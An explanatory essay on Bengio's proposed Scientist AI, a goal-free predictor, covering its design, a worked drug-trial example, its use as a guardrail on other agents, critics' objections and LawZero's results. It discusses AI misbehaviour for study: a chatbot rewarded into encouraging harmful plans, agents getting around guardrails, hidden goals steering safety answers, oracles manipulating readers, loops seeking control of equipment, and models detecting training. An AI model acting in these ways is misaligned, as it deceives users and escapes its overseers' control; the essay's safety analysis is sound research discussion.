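The therapy chatbot learned to encourage harmful plans because training rewarded it for how people reacted to its replies. Yoshua Bengio wants to build a question-answering system that never gets that kind of reward. He and twelve colleagues proposed it in February 2025 in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* and named it Scientist AI, after a theoretical scientist who tries to explain the world but not to change it.

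The system has two parts. A world model generates possible explanations of the data, each with a probability. An inference machine takes a question and a possible answer, and uses the explanations to estimate how likely the answer is to be true. For example, it might estimate a probability of 0.97 that a bridge will carry a certain lorry.

### Why it is supposed to have no goals

Bengio's team argues that an AI is a dangerous agent only if it combines intelligence, goals and ways of acting on the world. A person with locked-in syndrome, who is conscious but almost completely paralysed, may be very intelligent and have many goals but can't carry them out. Scientist AI would be highly intelligent, but it would have no goals and could act only by reporting probabilities.

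In this account, a system has a goal if it prefers one outcome to another, all else being equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that labels photographs has no preference if training only makes its labels fit the data, but it would have one if its developers weighted cats twice as heavily as dogs in training.

Scientist AI would also keep no memory between questions, so it would have nowhere to store a lasting goal and couldn't carry out a plan over several questions. It wouldn't have built-in situational awareness either, meaning knowledge of what it is and what is happening to it.

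Yudkowsky argued that any system that reliably answers hard questions has to steer its search towards correct answers. Scientist AI would do this too, but it would search for explanations that fit the data, not for ways to influence its readers.

### How developers would train it

Language models learn to continue text that people have written, so they may also pick up the writers' motives, such as a wish to stay alive. In a more detailed design from 2026, Bengio and colleagues propose first rewriting the training data to separate claims from facts. For example, the data would record that the Flat Earth Society said the Earth is accelerating upwards. That record would be true even though the claim is false. Only direct measurements, completed computations and proven statements would count as facts. For everything else, the system would have to work out whether the claim was true and why somebody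 made it.

The world model assigns higher probability to explanations that are short and fit the data. Each extra bit of length halves an explanation's starting probability, so an explanation ten bits longer than another starts out 1,024 times less probable.

Developers would then use the world model to train the inference machine. The rules of the board game Go fit on a page, but playing it well takes a large neural network, which can learn by practising on games generated from the rules. The inference machine could likewise practise on examples generated by the world model, so it would need less real-world data. With more computing power, its answers should get closer to the correct probability for each question, given the data and the starting weights.

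Researchers have so far tried these methods only on short theories about particular subjects. The search could also miss a good explanation. Bengio's team compares it to a person with very poor sight trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. If the system missed the right explanation, it would average over the wrong ones and might be confidently mistaken. Giving it every theory scientists have already proposed would help, but the list might still be incomplete.

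### A question about a drug

Suppose a patient asks whether a new drug will help her, and the only evidence is a small trial in which most people recovered. The world model generates three explanations. The numbers in this example are made up.

| Explanation | Starting weight | Chance of the trial's results | Weight after the trial | Chance the drug helps her |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The drug helps nearly everyone | 4 | 10% | 50% | 90% |
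| It helps only people with a certain gene | 1 | 24% | 30% | 30% |
| It does nothing, and people recovered on their own | 4 | 4% | 20% | 0% |

The gene explanation takes two more bits to state, so it starts with a quarter of the weight of each of the others. Each explanation's weight after the trial is its starting weight times the chance of the trial's results under that explanation, scaled so that the weights add up to 100%. The inference machine then uses these weights to average the predictions: 0.5 × 90% + 0.3 × 30% + 0.2 × 0% = 54%. A system that relied only on the leading explanation would have predicted 90%.

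Now suppose the manufacturer writes in its leaflet that the drug helps nearly everyone. The system treats this claim as evidence, not as fact, and estimates how likely the manufacturer would be to write it under each explanation. If the chance is 90% when the claim is true and 60% when it isn't, the three weights become 60%, 24% and 16%, and the answer rises to 61%.

A chatbot trained on patients' ratings might answer differently. If 80% of patients give a thumbs-up to "Yes, it should help" and only 50% to "The chances are a bit better than even", training favours the confident reply whatever the trial found.

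Rewards don't always lead to a worse answer. If developers used a proper scoring rule to score the chatbot's forecasts against whether patients got better, its best answer would also be 61%. But if a confident forecast makes patients feel better, this score could favour overconfidence, as it did in the bank example. Scientist AI would learn only from data collected before it answered, so its training would never reward a forecast for its effect on patients.

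### Designing experiments and checking agents

Some questions can't be settled without new data. Scientist AI would suggest experiments according to how much each one should reduce uncertainty about the explanations, measured in bits. A yes-or-no question is worth a full bit only if both answers are equally likely.

One trial might compare people who have the gene with people who don't, which would show whether the gene explanation is right. That explanation has a weight of 24%, so the trial would yield 0.80 bits of information on average. Another trial might compare the drug with a sugar pill, which would show whether the drug does anything. This trial would yield 0.63 bits on average, because the explanation that the drug does nothing has a weight of only 16%. An experiment yields no information if all three explanations predict the same result.

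The system would learn to estimate these values without running any experiments. In training, it would pick an experiment, assume that one of its explanations was true, generate a result and calculate how informative that result was. People would carry out the real experiments and add the results to the data, whereas in the GPT-5 project robots ran the model's designs once a program had checked them.

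Scientist AI could also serve as a guardrail that checks the actions other AI systems propose. *AI Safety* (2026) gives the example of an agent that proposes to install a software patch. Suppose the agent works for a hospital that has told it not to interrupt care, and the patch would take the booking system offline for five minutes. Scientist AI might assign an 80% probability to the rule covering only treatment, which the patch would almost certainly not affect, and a 20% probability to it covering every hospital system. The chance of breaking the rule is then about 20%. If the hospital accepts no more than 1%, the guardrail blocks the patch, whereas a system that considered only the more likely interpretation would allow it.

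Bengio's team says the guardrail must be at least as capable as the agent it checks, because a smarter agent might find a way around it. That condition is hard to meet for a system built by new methods. *AI Safety* suggests supplementing the guardrail with partly independent controls.

### The team's answers to objections about oracles

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* acknowledges that an oracle trying to be accurate over the long term might make the world more predictable. The paper's main defence against this is to train Scientist AI on a fixed set of data. Nothing the system does to the world would change that data, so it can reduce its error only by changing its internal numbers.

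Another defence is that every question has one correct probability, so the system has no choice of answers to exploit. This is strictly true only if training is perfect. An approximate system will make errors, and the question is whether those errors could together form a plan. There is also still a choice to make when several forecasts would be self-fulfilling, though Heitzig points out that the program around the predictor makes it.

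The team also considers whether an explanation could contain a hidden agenda. An explanation of the drug trial might include instructions to promote the manufacturer, but those instructions would make it longer without making it fit the data better. Planning a takeover would also use computing capacity the system needs for accurate predictions. The sceptic in the debate about escape argued much the same about modelling readers' reactions.

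The argument about length works well against useless additions to an explanation, but less well against a goal hidden in the neural network, because the penalty applies to the explanations and not directly to the network. Bengio and colleagues conceded in 2026 that such a network could give sensible explanations while steering the answers that matter for safety. They would have the system write out intermediate steps, such as "she has the gene", with a probability for each, so that people could look for signs of steering. This check would miss a goal that never appeared in words, but they argue that such a goal would have to produce a coordinated pattern of errors, which training would penalise.

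### What the critics say

Critics who like the general direction think the proposal draws too sharp a line between agents and other systems. One gives the example of a program that only rates chess moves. If someone always plays its highest-rated move, the program wins games like any other chess computer, although nothing inside it has changed.

This critic also expects a powerful enough system to form hypotheses about itself. Its data would probably include articles about Scientist AI, and it couldn't predict next year's medical research well without considering the AI systems that researchers use. Bengio and colleagues largely accept this in their 2026 paper, where an honest predictor can forecast the effects of its own published answers. If so, the system's safety has to depend on its having no preference among the effects it foresees, rather than on its ignorance about itself.

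The critic adds that a mistaken world model could have much the same effect as a lasting goal, even if the system never lied or hid anything. If the system always underestimated the side effects of one company's drugs, doctors would prescribe more of them, just as if the system wanted the company to succeed, and this could do real harm. But the mistake wouldn't adapt, so doctors who noticed it could correct for it, whereas an agent with that goal would look for another way to help the company.

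### Whether using the answers in a loop makes an agent

Bengio's team acknowledges that people could turn Scientist AI into an agent, deliberately or by accident. Someone could write a program that queries Scientist AI about what an agent would do next to reach a goal, takes that action, adds the result to the next query and repeats the process. The results accumulated in the query would replace the memory that the designers left out. Every answer could be a true statement about what such an agent would do, while the program as a whole pursued the goal.

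Some critics go further and say that the system becomes an agent as soon as people do the experiments it suggests or act on its advice in any way. A defender of the proposal replied that powerful agents are worrying because they choose their outputs to bring about certain results, even when people try to prevent those results. An answer chosen for its truth does not depend on what people will do with it.

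Suppose a doctor always does the opposite of what the system's answer suggests. An agent that wanted the patient to take the drug would tell the doctor it was useless. Scientist AI would still report 61%, because the doctor's habits don't change how likely the drug is to help the patient if she takes it. Researchers could test for this difference by telling a system different things about its reader and seeing whether its answers to such questions changed.

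This is a good reply to the claim that acting on an answer is enough to make the system an agent, but it depends on developers having managed to build a system that chooses its answers only for their truth. The defender also explicitly set aside self-fulfilling predictions. He or she accepted that connecting an oracle to the world in a loop could produce a dangerous agent, but was much less worried about asking it for a single plan.

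A question can also introduce a goal. If an owner asks which code would make a robot produce the most batteries, the true answer is the code that does so, even if it ignores everything else the owner cares about, and the owner may then run it. Bengio's team recognises that asking for plans could bring back the danger of instrumental goals, even without a reward, and relies on the guardrail to catch harmful plans.

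The danger of the research loop depends partly on how far ahead it looks, even if the predictor stays the same. Suppose that getting control of a better scanner would reveal nothing today but would add half a bit to each of the next ten experiments. A loop that chooses the most informative experiment for today would choose the gene trial, which is worth 0.80 bits. A loop that counts all ten future experiments would score the scanner at 5 bits and suggest getting it first.

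Critics and defenders largely agree that some kinds of training are more likely than others to produce an agent. A system trained for years to raise a company's share price, with constant feedback from the market, would almost certainly become an agent if it became capable at all. A system trained to match a fixed set of data is much less likely to become one. But one critic suspects that this safer kind of training produces a less capable system for the same amount of computing. If developers used more computing to catch up with their rivals, they might bring back some of the risk. Nobody has measured whether this would cancel the safety benefit.

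### Which assumptions the design changes

The claim that a single-minded oracle has no use for subtle means, such as manipulation, assumes that its only goal is to answer the current question and that it disregards anything that happens afterwards. Scientist AI is an attempt to get the same behaviour by training a system that has no goals. If it worked, the system would have no reason to manipulate anyone, so nobody would need to assume that manipulation takes more effort than answering. If a question was too hard, the system could report its uncertainty.

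Some questions would still need experiments with Scientist AI, as the claim about laboratories assumes, but the design is meant to make other assumptions behind that claim false. Its training score doesn't depend on getting a working battery or a cured patient, its available actions don't include controlling equipment, and when it looks for an experiment, it searches among informative tests rather than ways to acquire a laboratory. An owner could make all these assumptions true again by putting it in a loop with a distant goal and control of the equipment.

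The argument about laboratories also assumes that the tool has no other values strong enough to restrain it. Scientist AI wouldn't have such values either, so the guardrail would have to prevent harmful actions by an agent built from it.

### What LawZero has proved and tested

Bengio founded the non-profit organisation LawZero in Montreal in June 2025 to build Scientist AI. Its main theoretical result so far is a theorem in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues, which limits the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor:

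P(dangerous) ≤ *C* × *R*

The theorem groups the possible predictors by the size of their training error. *R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group, before considering which predictors training favours. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share.

Suppose a disaster could happen only if the predictor underestimated the danger in 20 separate safety checks. If a typical predictor in the group had a one-in-four chance of doing so in each check, independently, *R* would be about one in a trillion. If training could make predictors that make all 20 mistakes a thousand times more common, the limit would be about one in a billion. But a single weakness, such as a poor understanding of one class of drugs, might cause all 20 mistakes, and *R* could then be much larger.

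The theorem holds whatever the two numbers are, but it is reassuring only if their product is small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect a small product but have not measured either number. They also describe what the step that separates claims from facts must achieve, without providing a finished algorithm.

LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the result shows that accuracy and safety reinforce each other, but that the argument doesn't extend to larger agents built around the predictor. The theorem doesn't cover the critics' separate question of how much computing the safer method would need.

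On its research page, LawZero also describes an experiment on ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters. The researchers disturbed a model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, either by switching off parts of it or by adding random noise, and then asked the model which sentence it was processing when the disturbance occurred. The models could easily identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. After seeing examples, they could also learn to distinguish the two kinds of disturbance.

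Developers sometimes switch off parts of a network during training, so a model that could detect this might be able to tell that it was being trained. The experiment didn't test Scientist AI, and noticing a disturbance is much less than understanding one's situation. But the result is a reason to doubt that leaving any mention of the AI out of a question would keep a system from learning about itself.

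Everything else is still a plan. In July 2026, LawZero (2026) announced that the chipmaker Nvidia had donated computing resources, which LawZero will use to train and evaluate core components of Scientist AI at scale. In September, Canada and Germany committed up to C$300 million to the project, according to LawZero (2026). Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, published in November, reports that LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027 and that the system will first be used as a guardrail for AI systems such as Claude and Gemini.

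Bengio and colleagues want to train the full predictor from scratch, because an existing language model has already learned to imitate people. As a quicker experiment, they also suggest retraining an existing model with the new method and the rewritten data to see whether its safety and accuracy improve.
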